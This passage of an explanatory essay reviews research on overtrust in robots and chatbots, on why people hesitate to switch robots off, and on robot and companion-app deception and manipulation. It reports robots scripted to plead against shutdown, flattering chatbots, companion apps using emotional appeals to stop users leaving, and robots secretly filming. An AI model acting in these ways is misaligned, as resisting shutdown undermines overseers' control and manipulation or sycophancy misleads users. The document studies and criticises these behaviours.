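| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The cookies raised the share of people on their own who let the robot in from 19% to 76%, although they were no evidence that it had permission to enter. According to *Automaton We Trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, only one person considered whether the robot had permission. A member of one group asked the robot if it had a swipe card. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in.

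In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that each person may have expected somebody else to deal with the danger. This may also be why riders at Davis station walked past a stop button.

The study tested one robot on students, when a talking robot at the door was a novelty. One participant let it in so that she could post the video. People may also hold a door open out of good manners rather than trust. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* (2022) raises a similar doubt about a game in which players collected bricks with a humanoid robot. In about 30% of cases, players passed up a brick they could see was worth the maximum and took a hidden one that the robot pointed out, perhaps to be kind to it.

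The dormitory study also didn't compare the robot with a human stranger. People often let each other through locked doors. In 1999, undercover American inspectors followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The students may therefore have trusted the robot no more than they would have trusted a person. But a robot at the door has a camera, and people can't tell who controls it by looking at it.

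### Odd requests from a faulty home robot

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, tested whether people would obey a robot in a home. The companion robot either worked correctly or made mistakes, then asked participants to do strange things. According to Booth and colleagues, these included throwing away private letters and pouring orange juice into a flower pot.

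People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its mistakes did not substantially affect whether they did what it asked. The kind of request did matter. In particular, people were less willing to do things they couldn't undo.

Participants may have assumed that the experimenters wanted the juice in the plant, and the letters were not their own. Still, people can call a robot unreliable and then do what it says, so manufacturers who test trust with questionnaires may misjudge how people will behave. In the dormitories, people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help the robot, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.38.

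### Whether newer studies confirm the pattern

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to that of the father's tablets in *Who Should I Believe?*. They showed 176 people a video in which a family healthcare robot tells a user at four o'clock to take some medication, but the user remembers the time as five. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 people chose the robot's time, 53 chose the user's and ten chose neither.

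In one version, the robot explained that a change to the schedule had come from an iPad on the family's shared account. With this explanation, 35% of people thought that somebody else had altered the information, compared with 5% without it. But the explanation made no statistically significant difference to which time they chose. Many people suspected that a child or partner had changed the schedule and took the medication anyway.

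The participants were imagining someone else's medication, and a digital schedule may well be more accurate than a person's memory. The robot also followed a script, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to one that converses freely. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of robots that use language models, concludes that these models often make overtrust worse.

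*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides more detailed numbers, though for chat assistants without bodies. Participants gave an answer, received advice from a language model and could then change their minds. When the researchers told them afterwards whether the advice had been right, they learned to rely less on a bad adviser. But a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded them 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their answer. Its success rate fell to a level not significantly above chance, 21%, only when they had been very confident. In final rounds without feedback, models changed the minds of 89% of unsure participants and 44% of confident ones.

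These results only partly support the older experiments. People start out trusting and give up that trust too slowly, but they do adjust when they learn what the right answer was. Overtrust should therefore last longer for errors a robot's owner may never notice, such as a pill given at the wrong time, than for errors the owner notices at once, such as a broken glass.

### What makes a robot seem more reliable than it is

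A human-like appearance or manner is one such influence, since it can increase trust without making a robot's grip firmer. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, argue that human-like looks and movements lead people to expect understanding and social skill that the robot may not have. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites findings that politeness, human-like faces and speech tend to increase trust.

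Fluent speech is especially misleading in a humanoid because different parts of the software handle talking and moving. A robot can correctly explain how to carry a bowl of soup and then spill it. Language models can also sound just as confident when they are wrong.

People don't reliably notice when an assistant merely agrees with them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and Deng, 2025) gave novices a chatbot that either endorsed or corrected their misconceptions. Only the correcting chatbot significantly improved their work, but novices rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% didn't notice the flattery.

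Undisclosed remote operation raises trust because owners credit the software with a person's work. Suppose an operator does half of a robot's jobs and gets 98% of them right, while the software does the other half and gets 60% right. An owner who doesn't know about the operator sees a success rate of 79% and will expect that rate, rather than 60%, when the robot works by itself.

### What helps people judge a robot correctly

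Publishing success rates is a good start, because people seem to understand them. Sheidlower and colleagues showed 112 people recruited online real results from robot arms doing 16 household tasks, with an average success rate of about 66%. Trust and confidence rose with the success rate, as they should. Participants also valued descriptions of how the robot had failed, which developers publish less often. A success rate counts "picked up the can and then stopped" and "dropped the can" as one failure each, though the first is a nuisance and the second could break a toe. Manufacturers also choose the tests behind their published rates, so they should give the number of attempts and describe the homes used for testing.

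A supervised trial period gives people evidence of how the robot performs in their own kitchen. Research on chat assistants suggests that a trial works if people learn each time whether the robot was right. The daughter should therefore check the tablets and keep a written list of errors, because her memory of the trial may be too forgiving. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had people watch videos of a robot picking things up and bet money either on the robot or on a coin toss. Successful attempts after a failure restored people's belief in the robot, which is reasonable if the failure was a fluke, but two successes aren't enough to show that.

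It takes a much longer trial to show that a robot is reliable than to show that it is unreliable. A robot that performs 40 risky actions a day performs 560 in a fortnight. If it fails at one in 1,000, or about 15 times a year, it has a 57% chance of getting through the fortnight without an error. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a family would need to see about 3,000 actions in a row without an error, which takes 75 days. For one in 10,000, it would take more than two years. Evidence for such low rates has to come from many homes at once, and a software update can immediately make it out of date.

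Explanations and displays of uncertainty have a mixed record. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people judge whether a plan was correct but had little effect on how much they trusted the planner. That is still useful, since the aim is better judgement, not more trust. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found that showing ten answers from the same model instead of one, to make uncertainty visible, had no statistically significant effect.

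A robot can sometimes detect a limit that people can't see. For example, the software described earlier predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026), this software can alert an operator, and its developers hope robots will eventually use it to avoid risky situations themselves.

One objection is that people soon ignore warnings. The Harvard students had signs on their doors and a recent e-mail about thieves who followed people in, but many still let the robot through. A home robot that warned people before each of its 40 daily risky actions would give 14,600 warnings a year, 99% of them needless.

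Fewer warnings would help. Suppose a monitor warned of 80% of errors in advance and raised a false alarm before 2% of the other actions. It would give about 400 warnings a year, roughly one a day, and 29% of them would be right. People might take these warnings seriously, but the monitor would still miss 29 errors a year, and a family that relied on it might no longer be watching for errors themselves.

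It is safer for the robot to change what it does. If its grip may not be secure, it can put the pan down and ask for help. If the father gives a different time from the one in its schedule, it can keep the tablets until someone has checked the label. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports Robinette and colleagues' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. But some of their volunteers followed a robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. A guide robot that detects a fault should therefore lower its arms, switch off its sign and stop giving directions.

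## Why people hesitate to switch a robot off

A family that notices its robot behaving oddly still has to switch it off. People don't always stop a machine when they could, as the escalator accident at Davis station showed, and a robot that talks or seems to watch them may give them another reason to hesitate. Since 2007, several research teams have tested this by asking people to switch off a robot after spending a few minutes with it.

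### Switching off a helpful robot

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people in Eindhoven play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38 cm robot with a movable, cat-like face. iCat worked with the player and suggested which colours to pick. Some players got good suggestions and others poor ones. The robot was also either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

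The researchers had told the players that switching iCat off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie, every version of the robot begged to stay on. Players switched it off by turning a dial, which slowed its speech until it fell silent. The table gives the average time from the order until the dial reached "off".

| | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
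|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 s | 15.3 s |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 s | 11.8 s |

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reports that a scientist forced them to, but according to the paper, they were free to leave it on and nobody urged them further.

Good suggestions and an agreeable manner each lengthened the delay by a statistically significant amount. But only eight people met the robot that was both clever and agreeable, and their times varied widely, so one or two very slow players could have raised the average a lot. Bartneck and colleagues advise treating the results with great care. Since iCat begged in every version, the experiment can't show what difference the begging made.

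### A robot that objects

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) studied this question with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities with it and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Some met a social version that joked and said it was looking forward to its birthday, while others met a functional version that politely recorded each answer and moved on. A hidden experimenter chose the robot's replies from a script.

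The experimenter then told each person over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." In 43 cases Nao objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!", and added that it was scared it would not get light again. In the other 42 it stayed silent.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. These counts combine the social and the functional robot, because the style of conversation made no statistically significant difference to the choice. It did affect how long people waited before they first tried to switch the robot off:

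| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social robot | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |
| Functional robot | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |

The times exclude people who never tried to switch the robot off. Timing began only after the robot had finished objecting, so these times can't be compared directly with those from Eindhoven.

Horstmann and colleagues had expected the social robot to be the hardest to switch off. They think the functional robot's objection confused people. Someone who has heard a robot chat about its birthday has already had to make sense of a machine that talks about itself, so a remark about fear is less surprising. People don't expect a robot that has only logged answers to plead not to be switched off, and they need time to work out what is going on.

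This explanation is plausible, and one other result supports it. How much people liked the robot had no measurable effect on how long they hesitated, although those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards. But the researchers came up with the explanation after seeing the result, and they didn't measure confusion. The objection mainly slowed down people who were keen on technology or had few negative feelings about robots, and some of them may have wanted to hear what the robot would say next. Times in the slowest group also varied widely (the standard deviation was 15.4 seconds), so a few very long waits probably account for much of that group's average.

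The 14 people who left the robot on gave one or more reasons. Eight felt sorry for it because it said it was afraid of the dark. Six didn't want to act against its will, three said they had been given a free choice, and two were curious whether it would keep talking. Two others were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's objection.

People's difficulty with the off button has drawn less notice than their response to the robot's plea, but it may matter more in an emergency. Of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off, only 36 succeeded at the first attempt. Eight needed four to seven attempts, and 11 needed the experimenter's help. A short press on the button produces a status report, and only holding it down shuts the robot off, as the experimenter had explained less than half an hour earlier. More people had trouble with the button than gave in to the plea,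 and the button is much easier to fix.

### Disobeying a person to please a robot

The participants in that study could leave Nao on without disobeying anyone. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, however, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 Hungarian students at the start to switch Nao off after finishing a task with it. The task was to find a route across a board of picture tiles. One group worked as the robot's equal, another as its supervisor, and a third only described a route to it. When the students reached for the button, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

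Thirty-five students, or 33%, did not switch Nao off. That is close to the 30% in the German study, despite the explicit instruction. However, the 35 include students who told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter then assured them that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it. This brief reassurance seems to have been enough, because everyone appears to have switched it off in the end. A third of the students therefore hesitated enough to say something, which is a much weaker finding than a third siding with a robot against a person.

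The students' position made no significant difference to what they decided, but supervisors were quicker to reject the robot's request and slower to grant it. On average, the students took 19.6 seconds to decide.

The evidence on attitudes is mixed. In a direct comparison, students who left the robot on had no fewer negative attitudes to robots than those who switched it off. Negative attitudes predicted switching off only in a statistical model that Őrsi and colleagues chose after trying several, and that model explained about a tenth of the variation. In the same model, students who reported more tension over the robot's request were more likely to leave it on. But they filled in the questionnaire afterwards, and two of its four questions on tension asked whether they had found it hard to decide, so students who left the robot on because they couldn't decide would naturally report more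 tension.

Nao pleaded with every student in this study, so we can't tell how many would have left the robot on without a plea. The German comparison remains the best evidence that a plea changes what people do. There, 13 of 43 people left the robot on when it pleaded, compared with 1 of 42 when it did not.

### What the hesitation means

All three teams interpret hesitation as a sign that people treat a talking machine somewhat like a living being. This fits a broader idea that psychologists call the media equation, which holds that people apply social rules to computers and robots without thinking about it. Eight of the German participants reported feeling pity, which is good evidence for this.

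A robot's behavior may matter more than its appearance. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, had a robot protest a command and found, in their initial results, that a humanoid shape did not significantly change how the people in charge behaved. But *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) found that people who watched videos of others mistreating robots felt more empathy the more human the robot looked. The results may differ because feeling sorry for a robot on a screen is easier than disobeying an instruction.

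People can also hesitate for reasons other than pity. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) had 65 adults aged 18 to 83 spend about ten minutes with the robot Pepper, then gave them a mallet and told them to hit the robot on the head. The experimenter stopped anyone who stood up to do so and asked what they had been thinking. Some had thought of Pepper as a social being. Others had worried about the cost, although the experimenter had described the robot as shatterproof, or hadn't believed that the mallet was meant seriously. Some had needed time to take in the instruction or had felt pressure from the experimenter. Riddoch and Cross point out that earlier researchers were speculating when they treated hesitation as a measure of how alive a robot seemed, because they had never asked participants why they hesitated.

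Hitting a robot is more drastic than switching it off, but the same doubts arise in the switching experiments. The Eindhoven players believed that switching the robot off would permanently destroy its memory. Bartneck and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverer robot may have seemed more expensive, and people are slower to destroy expensive things. In the German study, the experimenter mentioned the off button while explaining that the computer was still saving data, so a careful person might have waited for it to finish. That can't explain the effect of the robot's plea, since everyone heard the same announcement.

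Participants probably also hesitated because they were unsure what the experimenter wanted. On a scale from 1 ("request") to 5 ("free choice"), the German participants rated the sentence about switching off at 2.9 on average, and their answers varied widely. When the laboratory's own robot begged to stay on, they could reasonably wonder whether the begging was part of the test.

Pity therefore explains some of the hesitation, but we can't tell from the studies how much. Several of the causes are easy to address in a household. The manufacturer can leave out the plea, which would violate non-resistance anyway, and print a note next to the button saying that stopping the robot erases nothing. The owner can tell everyone in the home, including visitors, that they may press the button, and let them try it on the first day. Őrsi and colleagues suspect that people who know how a robot works are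 less likely to think it has intentions, though they note that nobody has yet shown this.

### Why a dangerous robot might be different

These robots had finished their task and were sitting or standing there, endangering no one, when participants had to decide whether to switch them off. A mother who sees a humanoid carrying a hot pan towards her son is unlikely to hesitate for 14 seconds out of concern for its feelings. The participants had no reason to hurry, and even those whose robot stayed silent took four to five seconds, about four times as long as the G1 in the Siemens cell needed to stop.

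The results probably apply better to doubtful cases. Suppose a robot grips the father's arm a little harder than usual, or walks into the same chair twice. Stopping it would be sensible but wouldn't seem urgent, and someone who was unsure might be swayed by its friendly manner or the thought of an expensive repair. No experiment has tested this. Researchers could do so safely by having a robot behave in slightly worrying ways and recording when people reach for the button.

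Authority can also lead people to override their reluctance to harm a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which people believed they were giving electric shocks to a robot. The participants showed compassion for the robot and felt uncomfortable, but all of them went up to the highest voltage on the experimenter's instructions. Someone unsure about switching off a robot at home has no experimenter to insist or reassure them.

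### An arm that goes limp or folds up

Even a robot that doesn't speak can make people uncomfortable about switching it off. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes in front of an industrial robot arm with seven joints and no face. The arm leaned forward and moved from side to side as if following their work. The researcher then asked each student to press the power switch "to prevent overheating".

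For 20 students, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed, as such arms normally do. For the other 20, the arm slowly curled inwards until it had folded up, and then the motors switched off. Afterwards, the researchers asked the students to describe the experience.

| | Arm went limp | Arm folded up |
|---|---|---|
| Described the movement in negative terms, such as "dying" | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
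| Described it in neutral terms, such as "going to sleep" | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Liking, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| How alive it seemed, from 1 to 5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| How intelligent it seemed, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

One student called the collapse "tragic", and another found it aggressive and said the robot had looked helpless. Of the 20 people who saw it, 18 suggested a different movement, often one close to the folding that the other group had seen.

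The difference in wording is large for such a small study. This arm had just greeted the students with a nod and appeared to take an interest in their screws, so they may have found it more lifelike than they would other machines. They also switched it off only once and described it straight afterwards, so we don't know whether the collapse would still bother them after a week.

Oberlender and Erel measured people's feelings but not their hesitation, which matters more for safety. The arm moved only after the student had pressed the switch, so its movement could not have affected that decision. It could affect the next one, which leaves designers with a dilemma. If a robot goes limp, people may be reluctant to switch it off again because doing so looks like killing or breaking it. A robot that curls up to sleep is more pleasant to switch off but seems more alive, and if the Eindhoven team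 is right, people hesitate longer over a robot that seems alive.

It isn't known which effect is stronger. The obvious test is to have the same people switch the arm off every day for a few weeks and measure how long they take. Until then, a home robot should probably lower itself gently, as a humanoid has to anyway, but without acting out sleep. Some students who saw the arm fold up said only that it had gone back to its place or its "home area". A plain parking movement might give more people that impression, and a short message such as "Stopped, nothing lost" would address the worry about damage.

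### Long ownership and grief

The longest of these encounters lasted minutes, but a family may live with a robot for years. Habit could make switching it off routine, or attachment could make it harder. In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) offer some evidence of attachment. They revisited 19 families who had hosted a reading robot for preschool children in 2021. Four years later the children had outgrown the robot's lessons, but 18 families still had theirs, and many kept it charged or had found new uses for it, such as playing music. Families talked about the robot with affection, though some may also have kept it because it still worked.

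Some owners grieve when their robot stops working for good. After Sony ended repairs for its robot dog AIBO, owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). Oberlender and Erel cite interviews in which owners called repairs "hospitalization", and report that some companies now offer funerals for robots beyond repair.

Children may find losing a robot harder than adults do. When Embodied announced the end of Moxie, it included a letter to help parents explain the news to their children, according to the website Aftermath. Videos online showed children sobbing and pleading for someone to save the robot. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed four such clips to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible. Participants most often named the company, but also parents, developers and the government. Many wanted the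 robot to keep some basic functions without the company's servers. Because the clips were chosen for the distress they showed, they can't be used to estimate how many children suffered or for how long.

Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, conclude from Embodied's announcements and owners' reactions that the company had no structured way of ending the relationship and left the emotional and technical work to parents. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that chatbot users coped better when they ended the relationship themselves and the end was clearly final. Those who blamed the company for a change that seemed reversible kept trying to get the old version back. These findings suggest that a robot manufacturer closing down might help families by giving them a firm date and a few weeks' notice, and by letting the child choose when to switch the robot off for the last time.

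## Which ways of influencing people are manipulative

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard Nao say it was scared of the dark left it switched on. If the robot had warned them that the hob was still on, some would probably have hesitated too, with good reason. Both remarks influence whether people switch the robot off, so whether a remark is manipulative must depend on how it influences them or whom it benefits.

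### Five ways to get someone to take a tablet

Suppose a robot is supposed to help the father with early dementia take his tablets at four o'clock. It could go about this in several ways:

- It informs him that it is four o'clock and the tablets are on the table.
- It persuades him with a reason he can assess, such as that he felt dizzy the last time he skipped them.
- It nudges him by putting the tablets next to his teacup. A nudge changes the setting of a choice but leaves every option open and easy to take.
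- It deceives him by saying that the nurse will phone at five to check, when she won't.
- It manipulates him by saying in a hurt voice that it thought he cared about it.

These categories overlap. The invented phone call is also manipulative if it works because he is afraid of the nurse. A robot can manipulate someone with true statements alone, for example by reminding a widower of his wife's death just before mentioning a paid companionship service.

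The definition of manipulation given at the outset, exploiting a weakness or bypassing a person's judgement, combines two rival accounts that often but not always agree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online manipulation, define it as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people decide.

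### The two accounts applied to four robots

The first robot's claim that it is afraid of the dark doesn't obviously bypass anyone's judgement. The people who felt sorry for Nao were weighing a reason, and fear would be a good reason if the robot had any. But the reason was false, so on the bypassing account, either a false premise counts as a way around someone's judgement or the plea is deceptive but not manipulative. On the exploitation account, the plea is manipulative because it uses people's compassion to keep a machine running. Compassion is hardly a weakness, though, and parents try to teach it, so the account has to cover any trait that others can turn against the person who has it.

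The second robot lowers its head and dims its eyes when a child puts it in the cupboard. This bypasses her judgement, because the gesture contains no claim she could assess and she feels sorry before she has thought about it. Whether it exploits a weakness depends on who sees it, since a four-year-old may lie awake worrying about the robot while an adult finds it funny.

A sad signal can also be honest. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya suggest that a household robot could play a sad tone when it needs help. If a wheel is stuck, the tone is accurate, and it stops when somebody frees the wheel. They also want home technology to leave people free to decide without guilt, but they have not yet tested their proposals.

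The third robot uses a coaxing voice to remind a patient to take his pills. The tone makes him more likely to comply without giving him any information, so under a strict version of the bypassing account it is manipulative, and so is a nurse's kind tone. If he wants to take his pills and just forgets, the voice doesn't exploit any weakness. But if he has refused and the robot keeps coaxing because he gives in when he is tired, it exploits his tiredness, even though the pills are good for him.

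The fourth robot recommends its maker's subscription. If it states the price and what the service does, it doesn't interfere with the father's judgement. But after the robot has helped him out of his chair for a year, he may hear its advertisement as advice from a carer. The exploitation account can explain why that is worse than a leaflet, but the bypassing account can explain it only if hiding the company's interest counts as bypassing.

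The exploitation account handles these cases better, since under it the salesman is manipulative and the kind voice is not. It is vague about what counts as a weakness, though, so it helps to ask whether the influence would still work if the robot explained it. A soft voice would probably still work if the robot said "I'm speaking softly because you find this easier", but a sad face would lose its effect if the robot said "I'm looking sad so that you'll leave me on". This test doesn't work for a small child or someone with advanced dementia, who may not follow the explanation, so someone who looks after their interests has to judge for them.

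### Danaher's three kinds of robot deception

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, defines robot deception as a signal that violates the expectations people normally attach to it and that serves some ulterior end. He distinguishes three kinds by what the signal is about:

- External state deception misleads people about the world. A diagnostic robot might exaggerate an illness to sell unnecessary treatment.
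- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as fear.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity that the robot does have. For example, it might turn its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Danaher thinks hidden state deception is the worst kind and calls it betrayal. Friends and relatives owe each other a loyalty that strangers don't, and companies market companion robots for that kind of role. A robot that secretly films its user violates the loyalty that its friendly manner led the user to expect. The manufacturer can't defend this by saying the robot is loyal to the company, because the user is the one who shares a life with it. The robot whose remote operator was watching its owner's kitchen betrayed her in this sense when it told her nobody could see the room.

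He also recommends asking whose motives a robot's words serve whenever it says something touching. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play, in which Roxane falls in love with a handsome young man because of letters that Cyrano has secretly written for him. The father could ask this question about the subscription.

### Whether a show of feeling deceives anyone

Danaher's most disputed claim is that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. His argument, which he calls ethical behaviourism, goes roughly like this:

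1. Nobody can look into another being's mind. A woman knows that her partner loves her only from how he behaves.
2. Facts about biology or brains don't outweigh behaviour that is consistent and complete. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue and behave normally, and nobody dismisses their feelings as fake.
3. So if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares for someone, that person is justified in treating its care as genuine.

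Danaher's claim is about what evidence people should act on, not what goes on inside the robot. People can still be misled, for example by eyes painted on a robot that can't see. They can correct the mistake by looking at more of the robot's behaviour.

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020), Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue mainly against Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who think that deception requires an intention to create false beliefs. The Sharkeys focus on the person who is deceived, and think that deception can be unintentional. A speckled moth deceives birds without intending to. Care homes give people with dementia ordinary baby dolls as therapy, and some residents come to believe the doll is a real baby and give up their own bed for it, though the toymakers didn't intend this. Today's robots have no feelings, so anyone who believes that a robot loves them is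 deceived, whatever its designers intended. The Sharkeys object only to deception that harms people or society.

The Sharkeys have the stronger argument about the robots now on sale. Danaher's second step compares behaviour with biology, but people can also consider how a robot came to behave as it does. A hidden experimenter chose Nao's words from a script, and knowing that weakens the evidence from its behaviour, whereas people have no similar reason to doubt a dog's whimper. Danaher's own standard also rules out Nao's plea about the dark as evidence if the robot shows no distress when left in an unlit cupboard all night. The two sides would still disagree about a robot that behaved affectionately and consistently for years.

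Mark Coeckelbergh compares such illusions to stage magic in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (2017). An audience can enjoy a trick without believing in it, and he argues that users help create the illusion. The Sharkeys accept this for an audience that knows something about robots, but not for small children or people with cognitive impairments. At three, the grandson probably believes that the robot is sad, though he may be playing along by the time he is six.

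Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people to each judge one of three written stories. In one, a robot tells a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot helping a colleague carry a couch says it will be sore tomorrow, so the colleague sends for someone else to do its share.

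| | Called it deceptive | How deceptive, 0 to 100 | Approval, −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | 93 of 169 (55%) | 62 | +23 |
| Secret filming | 117 of 161 (73%) | 78 | −75 |
| Pretended soreness | 92 of 166 (55%) | 60 | −39 |

People agreed with Danaher that hiding a capacity is the worst kind of deception. But a majority also called the pretended soreness deceptive, while 36 people said it wasn't and 38 were unsure. They rated the pretence about as deceptive as the lie to the patient but approved of it far less, presumably because the lie spared her pain. Each kind of deception had only one story, so we can't separate people's views on pretended feelings from their views on the couch story.

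Most of those who read about the filming blamed the owner of the house as well as the robot. About three quarters of those who read about the soreness thought that only the robot had deceived anyone, even though someone had designed it to make such remarks. Rosero told AIhub in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) that he wanted to examine how human-like design could be used to manipulate users. His results suggest one way this could happen, since a robot that seems to have feelings may draw attention away from the company behind it.

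Whether a robot is manipulating someone doesn't depend on whether its feelings are real. A person who really feels abandoned can use that feeling to make someone stay, and a robot with real feelings could do the same.

### When people say goodbye to a companion app

The most detailed evidence on emotional appeals comes from chatbots rather than robots. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined how chat companions reply when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of them. The share rose with conversation length and exceeded half in some of the longest, so an app that responds to goodbyes reaches its most engaged users most often.

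The team audited six popular apps. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies per app, and two researchers judged whether each reply used emotion to try to keep the user from leaving. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies did, with rates from 14% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

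Some of these apps offer thousands or millions of characters, many created by users, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. Some clingy replies may therefore come from characters that someone wrote to be clingy. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid such replies, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways for the comparison to prove that its business model is the reason.

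In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, then said goodbye as instructed. Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further chat, average | Would stop using the app, 0 to 100 |
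|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 s | 46 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 s | 70 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 s | 48 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 s | 60 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 s | 74 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 s | 43 |

Every appeal kept people longer than the neutral farewell. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained this in the researchers' statistical analysis. Curiosity explained why the "one more thing" reply worked, and anger led people to send more messages after the other appeals. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. In about three quarters, people repeated that they were leaving, and in over 40% they answered politely. After Jessie described grabbing one person's arm, the person offered to talk again later, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

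The participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than people who actually needed to leave. The neutral farewell also closes the conversation, while "one more thing" invites an answer, and anyone might stay to hear what it is. The experiment therefore reproduces the real tactic fairly well but is a poor measure of emotional pressure. An extra 82 seconds is trivial once, but if the effect lasted, which the experiment can't show, it would add up to more than eight hours over a year of nightly conversations.

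The most effective reply also annoyed people least. In the rating study, it did no worse than the neutral farewell, though that farewell was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now". A company that watched only for complaints would have no reason to remove it. In *How machines could manipulate your emotions*, Houser suggests that Nao's plea may show that people are largely immune to manipulation by robots as long as they are somewhat prepared. The chat experiments give this little support. People knew that Jessie was an AI, and in a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

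### What a body adds

In the app, Jessie could only describe grabbing someone's arm, but a humanoid robot could do it. It could also stand in a doorway or follow someone into the hall. A small robot can look at a child while she carries it to its cupboard. Physical presence alone also seems to make people more compliant. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), people were more willing to throw books in the bin when the robot asking them was in the room than when it appeared on live video.

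Children may be easier to influence than adults. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer and colleagues (2018) asked people which of several lines matched another in length. Three small humanoid robots at the same table sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Adults resisted the robots, although they did conform to a group of people. Children aged seven to nine answered correctly 87% of the time alone but only 75% with the robots present, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

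That result is worrying for a robot that talks to children every day, but it comes from a unanimous group of robots, and a home usually has one at most. The study also didn't compare the robots with voices or faces on a screen, so it can't show that their bodies mattered. In earlier experiments at dormitory doors and in a staged fire, people did what a robot asked, but none of those experiments tested an emotional appeal. Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiment on medication used a video. We can therefore still only guess how much a body would add to Jessie's "one more thing."

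A robot's body makes people likely to grow attached to it, even if it can't hold a clever conversation. Sharkey and Sharkey cite studies of adults who grew attached to robot vacuum cleaners and remote-controlled bomb-disposal robots, and of toddlers who bonded with a robot at their day-care centre over five months.

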